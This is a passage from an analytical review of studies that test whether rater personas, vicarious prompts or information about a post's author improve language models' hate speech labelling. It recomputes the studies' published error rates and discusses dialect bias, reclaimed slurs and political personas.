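The correction applies to a group's average over many posts, so it could show an operator that a model is too strict by one group's standards, but not which posts the model misjudged. The method for human guessers corrects individual posts, but it needs at least one judgement of each post from a member of the group. A platform could collect those judgements for appeals or a test set, but not for every post.

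## Whether a persona from the targeted group detects more hate speech

A persona that imitates a group's ratings poorly in general might still be useful for a narrower task. An operator could use a Muslim persona only for posts about Muslims and a Jewish persona only for posts about Jewish people, hoping that each would detect coded insults that an outsider would miss.

A persona from the targeted group could help the model understand a post better, or it could just make the model more likely to flag posts. *Activating the Annotator* (2026), a study of human raters, applies the same distinction by including a post only if someone with direct experience of the targeted group would plausibly read its meaning differently, "not merely more sensitively".

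### Six groups and two kinds of persona

*Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* makes the clearest claim that in-group personas reduce bias. It used 1,200 statements from ToxiGen, about 200 for each of six groups, with roughly half of the statements hateful. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (*ToxiGen*, 2022) created that dataset by showing GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, example sentences about a group and collecting the similar ones it wrote. Slurs and swearwords appear in fewer than 2% of the statements, so a model can't rely on them to find the hateful ones.

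Each targeted group had an in-group and an out-group persona. The out-group persona was White for posts about Black or Mexican people, Catholic for posts about Muslims or Jewish people, straight for posts about LGBTQ people, and a man for posts about women.

The short personas named only the identity. For the enriched ones, the system extracted keywords from the post, looked them up on Wikipedia, and used the results to write a detailed character. One post argued that people born abroad should not be allowed to live in the United States. The system searched for nativism, xenophobia and immigration, and turned the Catholic persona into Mrs Eleanor Ainsworth, a devout parishioner in a small rural town who wants stricter border controls.

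The table gives the macro-F1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model.

| Posts about | No profile | Short, in-group | Short, out-group | Enriched, in-group | Enriched, out-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.755 | 0.809 | 0.857 |
| Mexican people | 0.639 | 0.585 | 0.563 | 0.729 | 0.745 |
| Muslims | 0.715 | 0.648 | 0.635 | 0.637 | 0.579 |
| Jewish people | 0.656 | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.650 | 0.602 |
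| LGBTQ people | 0.669 | 0.639 | 0.574 | 0.781 | 0.727 |
| Women | 0.756 | 0.681 | 0.623 | 0.822 | 0.731 |

For all six groups, the model did better with the short in-group persona than with the short out-group persona, as the paper had predicted, but it did better than either with no persona. The paper's text obscures this by stating that results without a persona "typically fall between" those of the in-group and out-group personas. That is never true of the short personas and is true of the enriched ones only for posts about women.

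Most of the differences between in-group and out-group personas were also tiny. The published error rates imply that the Black persona missed 38 of 90 hateful posts about Black people and the White persona missed 40. With no profile, the model missed 30. For posts about Jewish people, the two personas missed the same number, and the Jewish persona did better because it wrongly flagged one fewer harmless post. The in-group persona caught appreciably more hateful posts only for LGBTQ people (nine more) and women (eight more).

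Adding up all six groups gives these approximate totals.

| Short personas, all groups | No profile | In-group | Out-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts missed, of about 580 | 291 | 347 | 372 |
| Harmless posts flagged, of about 620 | 40 | 26 | 24 |

Both kinds of persona made the model flag less of everything. To check whether they also changed its ability to tell hateful posts from harmless ones, one can estimate the AUC from the two error rates:

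$$\mathrm{AUC}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{z(1-\mathrm{FNR})-z(\mathrm{FPR})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here FNR is the share of hateful posts missed, FPR is the share of harmless posts flagged, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z$ is its inverse. The formula assumes that the model's underlying scores for hateful and harmless posts follow normal curves of equal width. It gives 0.86 with no profile, 0.85 for in-group personas and 0.84 for out-group personas. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that the short personas mainly made the model more lenient. That was the wrong change, since the model already missed half of the hateful posts without a persona.

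The paper's other prediction was that personas from the targeted group would flag more harmless posts. With short personas, this held for only three of the six groups, and the difference in each was about one post.

### What the Wikipedia material contributes

The enriched personas are better evidence for the paper's claim. The enriched in-group persona did better than the no-profile baseline for four groups, sometimes by a lot. For posts about LGBTQ people, it missed 37% of the hateful ones, down from 60% with no profile, though it wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless ones, up from 3%. It did slightly worse than the baseline for posts about Jewish people and clearly worse for posts about Muslims, where it missed 60% of the hateful ones instead of 48%.

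It is doubtful that group membership caused the gains, because enrichment also gives the model background information on the post's subject. Reading about xenophobia may make the model more likely to detect it, whichever persona it is given. For posts about Black people, enrichment raised the White persona's score by 0.10 and the Black persona's by only 0.05, leaving the White persona with the higher score. The same happened for posts about Mexican people. Giving the model the Wikipedia material without a persona would have separated the two effects, but the paper does not report such a test. Enrichment also adds no evidence of how members of the group judge posts, as training on real ratings would.

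The enriched straight persona wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless posts about LGBTQ people, more than three times as many as the LGBTQ persona. This also doesn't fit the theory that the in-group persona would be over-vigilant.

GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, was given only the enriched personas. The in-group persona did better for four groups and the out-group persona for the other two, and both missed 79% of the attacks on Jewish people. Without a baseline for this model, we can't tell whether either persona helped. Across the two models, the enriched in-group persona did better in eight of 12 comparisons. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, it would do at least that well about one time in five.

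The paper's examples of errors support the idea of insider knowledge more than its scores do. Out-group personas missed the statement that women can't be trusted to do anything important, while the in-group persona caught it. Out-group personas also wrongly flagged as hate speech a statement in which someone lists the anti-Jewish slurs people have called them. These examples are hand-picked, though, and the paper doesn't report how the model classified them without a persona.

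The paper also scores every persona against the same ToxiGen labels, which came from online crowd workers. If members of a group read some posts differently from other people, a persona that captured their reading perfectly would be marked wrong whenever the group disagreed with those workers. The experiment can therefore show whether a persona helps a model match general opinion about attacks on a group, but not whether it helps the model match the group's own opinion.

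### How people judge attacks on their own group

The argument for in-group personas assumes that people judge attacks on their own group differently from outsiders. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, tested this with about 136,000 labels from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which also records which groups each comment targets. For each group, they took the comments that target it and paired the labels of members with those of non-members. They then calculated the intensity $I$ and the prevalence $P$ of any difference:

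$$I=\frac{O-U}{O+U},\qquad P=\frac{O+U}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $O$ the number in which the member gave the harsher label, and $U$ the number in which the member gave the milder one. If members are harsher in 20 of 100 pairs and milder in 10, the intensity is 0.33 and the prevalence 0.30. An intensity of 1 means members gave the harsher label whenever the two labels differed.

Members and non-members of the targeted group judged hate speech significantly differently for 16 of 29 groups. Members were harsher for ten of these and milder for six, and the difference was usually smaller than 0.25. So people are somewhat more likely to see hate in attacks on their own group, but this is far from universal.

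Even these figures need some caution, because Giorgi and colleagues pair every member's label with every non-member's label on the same comment. A comment with 100 labels from each side contributes 10,000 pairs, while one with two from each side contributes four. The corpus's 70 most heavily rated comments could therefore dominate the results. Some groups also have very few raters. For instance, the corpus has over 12,000 labels on comments that target Muslims, but only 56 Muslim raters.

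Giorgi and colleagues then gave Solar, an open-weight model with 10.7 billion parameters, the full profile of each rater and had it label the same comments. They chose Solar partly because personas changed its labels more than they changed the labels of the three other models tried. This time they compared every combination of rater group and target group. People's labels differed significantly in 900 of the 1,950 combinations, and Solar's in only 65.

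In 36 combinations, both the people and the personas showed a significant difference. The correlation between their intensities was −0.105, so knowing that a group of people was harsher than others about a target did not help predict whether its persona would be too. For the three other models, the correlation was between −0.137 and 0.108. In one of the few matches, men were harsher than other raters about attacks on gay people, and so were personas of men.

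The prompt might have limited the personas' influence by leaving little room for personal judgement, because it defined hate speech in detail and instructed the model to count slurs as hate speech whoever their target was. But when the researchers tried simpler instructions, personas changed Solar's labels even less.

### A measure of agreement with outsiders

Piot and Parapar (2026), in *From Self to Other*, report a more encouraging result for one model. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B and Qwen 3 14B on the same corpus, with personas from five pairs of groups: men and women, White and Black people, Christians and atheists, liberals and conservatives, and straight and gay people. To measure what they call in-group sensitivity, they compared a group's labels with the majority label of everyone outside it:

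$$\Delta_{IG}=\kappa_{\text{targeted}}-\kappa_{\text{other}}$$

The first kappa covers comments that target the group, and the second covers all other comments. Piot and Parapar interpret a positive value as greater sensitivity to attacks on one's own group. Among human raters, the value was positive for Black (0.195) and gay (0.207) raters and negative for women (−0.156) and men (−0.148).

It measures agreement with outsiders, which does not directly show how readily a group flags comments as hateful. In the invented example below, outsiders consider 40 of 100 comments about women hateful.

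| Comments women consider hateful | Kappa with outsiders |
|---|---|
| The same 40 | 1.00 |
| The same 40 and 20 others | 0.62 |
| Only 20 of the 40 | 0.55 |

Women in the second row are the most sensitive to attacks on women and those in the third row are the least sensitive, but the two rows have similar kappas. The kappa in the second row is also well below that of women who agree with outsiders completely. If women and outsiders had a kappa of 0.8 on other comments, the measure would be negative for both rows.

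Llama's personas gave positive values for Black people (0.080) and gay people (0.329), which Piot and Parapar count as partly reproducing the human pattern. The value for gay people means that Llama's gay persona agreed with straight and other non-gay raters more often about attacks on gay people than about other comments. This measure can't show whether the persona also detected hate that those raters missed. The intensity calculated by Giorgi and colleagues is better suited to that question because it records which side gave the harsher label.

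### Personas that agree with each other but not with people

Piot and Parapar also examined whether personas disagree with one another about as much as people do. Nemo's personas came closest. The kappa between men's and women's majority labels was 0.649, and between Nemo's male and female personas it was 0.678. The values were also close for race (0.760 among people and 0.707 among personas) and religion (0.645 and 0.673), but not for ideology (0.812 and 0.328). Piot and Parapar suggest that Nemo's personas may be the best calibrated of the configurations they tried.

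However, the same personas had almost no agreement with human raters beyond chance. The kappa between Nemo's male persona and women's majority labels was −0.033, and between its female persona and men's majority labels it was −0.025. Against the majority of all raters, both personas scored −0.028. Men and women largely agree with each other, so a persona that represented either group well should have scored much higher.

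Two personas can agree with each other often and still match people's judgments no better than chance. Suppose people consider 50 of 100 comments hateful, and each persona flags 25 of those and 25 of the others. If the two personas give the same answer on 84 comments, their kappa is (0.84 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.68. But each persona agrees with people on only 50 comments, so its kappa with them is zero.

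Nemo's results may reflect a technical error. Without a persona, its kappa with the human majority was 0.53 to 0.71, depending on the set of comments. Those sets were smaller than the ones used to score the personas, but that can't easily explain a fall to zero. Qwen's kappa was negative, or worse than chance, even without a persona. Sachdeva and Boudol found that a hate scale built from the answers of nine newer models ranked comments from this corpus almost as people do (a correlation of 0.916). Combining nine models and ten questions makes that correlation higher than a single answer would achieve, but no agreement at all is still surprising. A mistake in matching predictions to comments, or in reading the models' answers, would produce such numbers. If there was no mistake, adding personas eliminated Nemo's agreement with the human majority.

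Piot and Parapar also write that personas improved on Nemo's no-profile baseline, but the persona figure measures agreement between two personas, while the baseline figure measures agreement with people.

### Asking the model to predict another group's view

A vicarious prompt has a model predict what another group will find offensive, which people find hard to do. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* found the most agreement between two groups' predictions when Democrats and Independents predicted what Republicans would find offensive, but neither group predicted Republicans' answers well. In an early test in the same paper, GPT-3.5's predictions agreed less with people than with the majority vote of nine older classifiers. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* found that switching between persona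 and vicarious wordings changed models' ratings little.

Piot and Parapar found a large difference for Llama 3.1 8B. Their vicarious prompts gave the model one identity and asked it to predict the view of the opposite group, so a female persona would predict men's labels. The table compares both these predictions and the persona's own opinions with the predicted group's actual labels.

| Persona and group predicted | Kappa, own opinion | Kappa, vicarious |
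|---|---|---|
| Woman predicting men | 0.033 | 0.425 |
| Man predicting women | 0.173 | 0.441 |
| White person predicting Black people | 0.168 | 0.466 |
| Christian predicting atheists | 0.004 | 0.387 |
| Gay person predicting straight people | 0.344 | 0.434 |
| Straight person predicting gay people | 0.492 | 0.462 |

Some gain is expected in this comparison because a woman's opinion shouldn't match men's labels perfectly. But the kappa between real men and women was 0.649, so a good female persona would have scored far above 0.033 without trying to predict men's labels. The gain from 0.033 to 0.425 therefore mainly reflects how badly the ordinary persona performed.

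The rest of the table supports this reading. The vicarious scores are all similar, while the scores for the personas' own opinions range from almost zero to 0.492, and the gain is large only where the ordinary persona scored badly. In the earlier comparison between personas, the kappa between Llama's Christian and atheist personas was exactly zero. Kappa is zero when one persona gives the same answer to every comment, because the two then agree only as often as chance would predict. The Christian persona's score of 0.004 suggests that it was giving nearly the same answer each time.

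An operator needs to know whether a vicarious prompt works better than a prompt with no profile. On the gender data, Llama's kappa with the human majority was 0.496 with no profile, slightly higher than its vicarious score for either men or women. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different comments and reference labels, but it gives no sign that the vicarious prompt did more than undo damage caused by the persona. For Nemo and Qwen, vicarious prompts did not help consistently, and agreement with people stayed close to zero.

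Piot and Parapar repeated the gender test with a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, and the benefit disappeared or became slightly negative. The larger model's male and female personas mostly agreed with each other (kappa of 0.898), so the persona's gender made little difference.

Longer descriptions had a similar effect on the 8-billion-parameter model. One prompt presented the identity as central to the person's experience and values. Another added a life story in which the person had often encountered language used to demean people like them.

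| Persona prompt | Kappa between male and female personas | Gain, man predicting women | Gain, woman predicting men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity only | 0.258 | 0.268 | 0.392 |
| Identity as lived experience | 0.579 | 0.186 | 0.123 |
| Life story | 0.937 | −0.191 | −0.325 |

The life story made the male and female personas almost identical, probably because both received the same account of encounters with demeaning language. This is another reason to doubt that the Wikipedia-enriched personas did better because of whom they represented, since details other than identity in a rich description can also change a model's verdicts.

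### Whether the best persona matches the target

If insider knowledge were why personas help, a religious persona should usually be the best at labelling attacks on a religion. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) tested 21 personas, each with a single characteristic, on 500 posts from HateXplain. Mistral Medium, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 120B each labelled every post as "normal", "offensive" or "hate speech" three times per persona.

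The researchers conclude that personas improve hate speech classification, but their results only partly support this. Eleven personas significantly reduced Mistral's average error, measured as the number of categories between its label and the correct one, but sixteen significantly increased Qwen's. GPT-OSS changed the least.

Even Mistral's improvement disappears when measured by macro-F1, which was 0.456 with no profile and averaged 0.459 with personas. The two measures can differ because calling a normal post "offensive" instead of "hate speech" halves the error, but macro-F1 counts both labels as wrong. Qwen's macro-F1 fell from 0.509 to 0.438, and GPT-OSS's fell from 0.488 to 0.484.

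The personas that helped most had little to do with the targeted group. For posts about religion, Mistral did best with the White, "not lonely" and atheist personas, and Qwen did best with no persona. The "not lonely" persona reduced Mistral's overall error from 0.72 categories to 0.55, as much as any racial or religious persona did. Yang and colleagues included loneliness because they thought lonely people might read more hostility into posts, so the "not lonely" persona isn't a true placebo, but it doesn't provide knowledge of coded insults either.

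GPT-OSS is only an apparent exception. Its Black persona did best on posts about race and ethnicity, but it also did best overall. It reduced the error by 0.05 on those posts and by 0.13 on posts that targeted nobody, whereas insider knowledge would have helped more on the posts about race and ethnicity.

A change in strictness fits these results better. All three models over-flagged, with or without personas, and the personas that did best tended to over-flag less. Mistral improved most on posts that targeted nobody, most of which were normal. On ToxiGen, Gemini was already missing half of the hateful posts, so short personas that made it more lenient worsened its results. Mistral was too strict on HateXplain without a persona, so personas that made it more lenient helped. An operator could probably get much of that benefit by adjusting the threshold or the instructions instead.

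Over-flagging remained common even with the best personas. With nearly all of them, GPT-OSS labelled as hate speech more than half of the posts that were offensive but not hateful.

Yang and colleagues also asked the models to pick out the words that justified each label, and compared these with the words human raters had highlighted. No persona significantly improved the match for any model, and several made it worse. The reasoning could also caricature the persona. Given the persona of someone with no formal education, GPT-OSS wrote "I ain't never been to school much" before calling a remark about White South Africans offensive. A platform that has to tell users which words led to a removal would not get better explanations by adding a persona, and might get worse ones.

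## Telling the model who wrote the post

Information about a post's author, unlike a rater profile, is meant mainly to reduce over-flagging. Software that analyzes only the text often misclassifies a community's ordinary speech as abuse. For instance, Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95%. In African American English, the sentence means "I saw him yesterday", which scored 6%.

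Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) give that example in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They also trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets. One classifier wrongly labelled 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of White users. It learned this from its training data, in which tweets that looked more like African American English were more likely to be labelled offensive (a correlation of 0.42). Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets.

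### An experiment with human raters

The people who labelled those tweets saw no information about who wrote them. Sap, Card and colleagues tested whether that information would have affected the ratings by asking Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to rate 1,351 tweets under three conditions. Each tweet received five ratings per condition, and each condition used different workers.

Raters in the control condition saw only the tweet. In the dialect condition, they also saw the dialect that software had assigned to it and were told to think of dialect as a proxy for the author's race. In the race condition, the instructions encouraged them to consider the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. All raters answered two questions about each tweet. The table shows the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

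| | Control | Dialect | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Information about race reduced the "yes" answers by 12 percentage points on the first question and 9 on the second. Information about dialect had a statistically clear effect only on the first question.

This evidence is about human raters. Three quarters of them were White, and Sap, Card and colleagues acknowledge that not wanting to seem prejudiced could have influenced their answers. The percentages also combine harmless and abusive tweets, both of which were deliberately included in the sample. Raters may have corrected their misreadings of the dialect, or they may have become more forgiving of everything written in it, including real abuse. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a 2022 survey of the field, warns that telling raters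 about an author's race or dialect can reinforce their implicit biases instead of suppressing them.

### What models do with dialect

Language models seem to react the opposite way. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 label seven hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers flagged harmless tweets in African American English more often than harmless ones in standard English. When the prompts mentioned dialect, even more of the tweets in African American English ended up in categories such as "hate" and "offensive".

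The further increase is probably harmful because the bias was already towards over-flagging, though a higher rate could also mean that the models caught more real abuse. The result differs from the human experiment, possibly because a model can usually recognise the dialect without help. Naming the dialect then adds little information and may just strengthen the model's existing associations with it.

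Those associations are unfavourable, even in fairly recent models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 20 messages, each written in two versions that differed only in dialect features such as "ain't" and double negatives. Eighteen of the models labelled the African American English version toxic more often, and all 19 detected anger in it more often. The average difference in toxicity labels across all 19 models was nine percentage points.

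Törnberg also put names typical of different ethnic groups into 211 short biographies, which is closer to stating someone's identity. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive than people with White names, but the average difference was only 1.2 points, and it was statistically significant in one model. All 19 rated people with Black names as more hireable, by 3.1 points on average, whereas they rated writers of African American English as much less hireable. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models to avoid the kind of discrimination that is easiest to spot. Stating an author's identity could therefore lead a model to rate them worse on one question and better on another. The test used biographies rather than posts, so it doesn't show which would happen in moderation.

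Rater profiles are a poor remedy for dialect bias. In *Testing LLMs' Sensitivity to Sociodemographics in Offensive Speech Detection*, Draetta, Lo and colleagues (2025) gave five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the race, gender and politics of real raters. They used 627 posts from *Annotators with Attitudes*, many of them in African American English. For Llama 3.1, the most accurate model, adding a full profile left the label unchanged 97.5% of the time.

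Draetta and colleagues conclude that Llama over-flags African American English. When it called a text in the dialect offensive, the human rater agreed only 64% of the time, compared with 87% for other texts. But the raters judged texts in the dialect offensive less often (38% of the time, compared with 66%), and a model's flags are less often right when fewer texts are offensive. Llama's false positive rates were almost the same, at 26.8% for the dialect and 25.8% for other texts.

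Swearing made a much larger difference. Llama wrongly flagged 42.5% of the harmless cases that contained vulgar language and 15.7% of those that did not. It flagged an affectionate greeting because of one word, and a complaint about cockroaches in a basement for being derogatory towards "a group of insects". Törnberg's matched pairs are better evidence on dialect itself because they hold the content constant, but in real posts vocabulary may matter more than grammar.

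Giving a model a Black rater persona might make it more tolerant of African American English. Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2024) tested such personas in *Personas with Attitudes*. They took short descriptions of people that didn't mention race or politics, inserted the word "black", and had two small models rate anti-Black posts and posts in the dialect using both the original and edited descriptions.

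More tolerance would not necessarily be the right result, though, since Black and White raters in *Annotators with Attitudes* showed no clear difference on such posts. A much more lenient persona would reflect an assumption about Black readers rather than their ratings. It also would not tell the model that the post's author was Black, which a reader needs to know to interpret a reclaimed slur.

### Reclaimed slurs

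A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the targeted group now use among themselves, often with affection or pride. Keyword-driven software handles such language badly. *SLAyiNG* (2025) presents a dataset of harmless queer slang and tests two toxicity classifiers on it. They flagged 7.8% and 31.2% of the examples, and those with reclaimed slurs scored among the most toxic.

*IYKYK* shows that how well Perspective's scores match human judgments can depend on who raters think wrote the post. Black, LGBTQ and women raters judged posts containing a slur for their own group, first supposing that a member of the group had written the post and then that an outsider had. *IYKYK* compares Perspective's scores with the share of raters who would want each post reported. For the n-word, the average gap between the two was 0.42 when raters supposed a Black author and 0.14 when they supposed an outsider.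 Perspective gets no information about the author, and its scores for posts with this word were closer to how raters judged outsiders. For the slur against gay people, the gap was almost the same for either author, and for the slur against women, it was slightly smaller for an in-group author.

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested whether a model can use a statement about who wrote a post. They took 109 tweets by non-binary people and made versions of each with eight different LGBTQ slurs. Six gender-queer raters, two for each version, judged whether it would be harmful if a member of the group had written it and if an outsider had. They rated 15.5% of the posts harmful if written by a member and 82.4% harmful if written by an outsider.

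The definition of harm accounts for part of that gap. Most of its criteria, such as using a slur pejoratively or attacking a minority, apply only to outsiders. The models received the same definition, so once the prompt identified a post's author, they mostly had to apply a written rule.

They did this poorly. With no information about the author, only 18% to 24% of the flags from GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral were right by the standard for in-group authors, and flagging every post would have achieved about 16%. Adding the sentence "An ingroup member wrote the following post" raised GPT-3.5's F1 from about 0.30 to 0.39, and hardly changed the other two. (The paper's discussion mentions an average fall of 19.8% in F1 when models know the author is in-group, which doesn't match these results.)

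When the prompt said an outsider wrote the post, F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.81 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.65 to 0.80 for Llama 2, but fell for Mistral. The gains came mostly from flagging more posts. Since raters considered 82% of these posts harmful, a program that flagged all of them would have scored 0.90.

The results look better for the 464 posts whose wording made it clear that the author belonged to the group, for example by saying "some of us". Dorn and colleagues emphasise the models' low scores on these posts. The scores are low partly because so few of the posts were harmful that most flags were almost bound to be wrong. The published recall figures are consistent with a total of 15 harmful posts, and together with the precision figures they imply roughly these counts.

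| | No author information | Told the author is in-group | Told, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, harmless posts flagged, of 449 | 270 | 160 | 70 to 100 |
| GPT-3.5, harmful posts caught, of 15 | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Llama 2, harmless posts flagged | 200 | 200 | 70 |
| Llama 2, harmful posts caught | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Mistral, harmless posts flagged | 130 | 50 | 20 |
| Mistral, harmful posts caught | 11 | 6 | 5 |

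Adding one sentence about the author cut over-flagging by about 40% for GPT-3.5 and 60% for Mistral, though Mistral then missed most of the harmful posts. Unlike with rater personas, some leniency is correct here, because the same words are much less likely to be harmful when a member of the group writes them. Changing the flagging threshold for everyone couldn't limit that leniency to group members.

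The last column is harder to interpret because the prompt included four worked examples, each with a post, its author's group, a harm score and an explanation. The examples seem to have helped Llama 2 considerably and may explain much of the improvement on their own, but they were never tested without a statement about the author. All three models date from 2023.

### Newer models and divided communities

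In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) ran a more recent test on the 300 posts from *IYKYK*. They asked whether each slur was reclaimed or derogatory, first with only a description of the task and then with a prompt that added definitions and presented reclaimed use as occurring among members of the community. The longer prompt brought GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation service closer to the raters' majority labels, but it made Llama 3 and a small model called WildChat worse.

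This is only indirect evidence that stating the author's identity helps, because the prompt changed several things at once. The raters had also answered the question assuming that the author was in-group, and the bare prompt left that assumption out. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from asking the models the same question as the raters.

The explanations suggest that the models used the added text superficially. Words from the definitions, such as "identity" and "camaraderie", became the leading terms in explanations of why a slur was reclaimed. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most distinctive word in explanations of why uses of the n-word were *derogatory*. Chance and Chang conclude that the definitions changed how models justified their decisions more than how they made them.

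Even with the longer prompt, the systems agreed little with the raters. Almost every system had a kappa below zero for the n-word. The raters hardly agreed with one another either, though Chance and Chang treat the low agreement as a failure of the systems. The raters' Krippendorff's alpha was −0.03, no better than chance, when they judged whether the n-word was reclaimed, supposing the author was Black. It was 0.10 for the slur against gay people and 0.21 for the slur against women. No model could agree closely with a majority label that depends so much on which few people happened to rate the post.

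Dorn and colleagues' raters agreed far more than the *IYKYK* raters, with a kappa of 0.80 for in-group authors. They had a detailed definition to apply, and the researchers removed 88 posts on which raters flatly disagreed. The *IYKYK* raters had no training and used their own judgement. Telling the model that the author belongs to the group therefore settles a case only if the platform has already decided what members may say. Otherwise, a model told that the author is Black still has to choose between the judgements of Black readers who disagree.

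### Where the author's identity would come from

All of these tests either supply the author's identity or assume it. A platform would have to ask users for it or infer it, and inference is unreliable. Dorn and colleagues say it is sometimes impossible to work out group membership from a short text. Dialect is also a weak guide to race, because many Black people don't write in African American English online and some people of other races do. In a collection of tweets by people who had stated their race, Sap, Card and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between how much a tweet looked like African American English and whether its author was African American.

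A profile biography is a more promising source. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect reclaimed LGBTQ slurs in English, Italian and Spanish posts. One track supplied only the posts, and another added their authors' biographies for Italian and Spanish. Nineteen teams submitted 61 entries to the first track and 27 to the second.

Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, used a language model to estimate, from each post and its author's biography, how likely the author was to be LGBTQ. They trained a smaller model on these estimates as a step towards classifying the slurs. They warn that the component is not meant for "identifying, inferring, or exposing" anyone's LGBTQ identity, but it works by inferring that identity. A platform that adopted the method would be making such guesses about users who never agreed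 to it.

Such guesses could endanger people who hide their sexuality or gender identity for safety. Relying on voluntary disclosure would also hurt them if the system treated anyone without a stated identity as an outsider, because it would apply the stricter standard to their posts. When Dorn and colleagues' prompt named an outsider as the author, GPT-3.5 caught 80% of the posts considered harmful from an outsider, up from 64%. Such a system would judge a closeted author's harmless posts just as strictly.

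People can also lie. Users write their own usernames and bios, which are among the author details in Liu and colleagues' prompt. None of the experiments included false claims, but Dorn and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of their effect. If a share $r$ of the people who claim membership are telling the truth, the proportion of their posts that is harmful is

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{claim})=0.155\,r+0.824\,(1-r).$$

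If nine in ten claims are honest, 22% of the posts are harmful, and if seven in ten are honest, 36% are. The share reaches half when slightly more than half of the claims are false. So a claim could remain useful evidence even if a fair number of people lied. But the estimate is optimistic because it assumes that liars write the same posts as other outsiders. People who add a false identity to a bio to get a slur past the filter are probably more likely than other outsiders to write harmful posts, and more people would do this once they learned that it worked.

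There is a better rationale for telling a model who wrote a post than for giving it a rater profile, but less evidence that it helps. The author's identity can change whether a post is harmful, and people revise their judgements when they learn it, whereas a rater's race or gender does little to predict how that person will judge a given post. But few studies have tested author information in language models. The clearest benefit appeared in three models released in 2023, and mentioning dialect appears to have made over-flagging worse. Another drawback is that author information concerns a real person, while a rater profile can describe an imaginary one.

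Appeals may be the most defensible place to tell the model who wrote a post. After the platform removes a post, its author could choose to explain their connection to the word. The platform then wouldn't have to infer anyone's identity, and a human moderator could check whether the explanation was plausible. But the post would already have been down for a while, and authors who prefer not to explain themselves wouldn't benefit.

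## Political and national profiles, and who chooses them

Before an operator can write a rater profile, someone has to decide whose judgement the model should imitate, and that is a decision about moderation policy. This is especially clear with political profiles. If users learned that a platform had told its model to judge posts as a conservative or a liberal, few would be reassured to hear that its accuracy hadn't changed.

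### Political personas

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, measured the effect of such a choice. They had six open-weight models complete the Political Compass Test while playing each of 200,000 synthetic personas. The test has 62 questions and places people on two scales, economic left to right and socially authoritarian to libertarian. For each model, the researchers selected 100 extreme personas from each of the four combinations, such as left-libertarian. Three models then used these personas to label 10,000 posts as hateful or not, and three that can read images did the same for 458 memes.

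| Model and material | Accuracy, no persona | Average accuracy with personas |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, posts | 77.4% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, posts | 80.8% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, posts | 78.0% | 78.3% |
| Idefics3 8B, memes | 61.6% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, memes | 63.8% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B, memes | 72.1% | 71.0% |

Civelli and colleagues call these changes negligible. That is fair for the posts, but the smaller Qwen model lost 6.5 points on memes. With personas, it flagged only 3% to 6% of the memes, although about 45% were hateful.

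Accuracy can hold steady even when the errors are opposite. The published rates for the two Llama models imply roughly these counts per 10,000 posts.

| | 8B, authoritarian right | 8B, libertarian left | 70B, authoritarian right | 70B, libertarian left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts missed, of about 2,200 | 680 | 610 | 570 | 360 |
| Harmless posts flagged, of about 7,800 | 1,400 | 1,570 | 1,540 | 1,850 |
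| Accuracy | 79.2% | 78.3% | 78.9% | 77.9% |

Switching the larger model from the authoritarian-right profile to the libertarian-left one would catch about 210 more hateful posts and wrongly flag about 310 more harmless ones. Accuracy falls by only one point because the additional correct flags offset most of the additional wrong ones. In the smaller model, the same switch has about half the effect on harmless posts and a third of the effect on hateful ones.

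If scores follow normal curves, the AUC estimated from these error rates is 0.84 for both corners in the smaller model. Its personas therefore did little more than move the threshold. In the larger model, the estimate is 0.85 for the authoritarian right and 0.88 for the libertarian left. Lower agreement among the authoritarian-right personas (a kappa of 0.85, compared with 0.91) could explain this gap, because averaging over personas with different thresholds lowers the estimate. The left-wing personas may therefore not be better at recognising hate speech.

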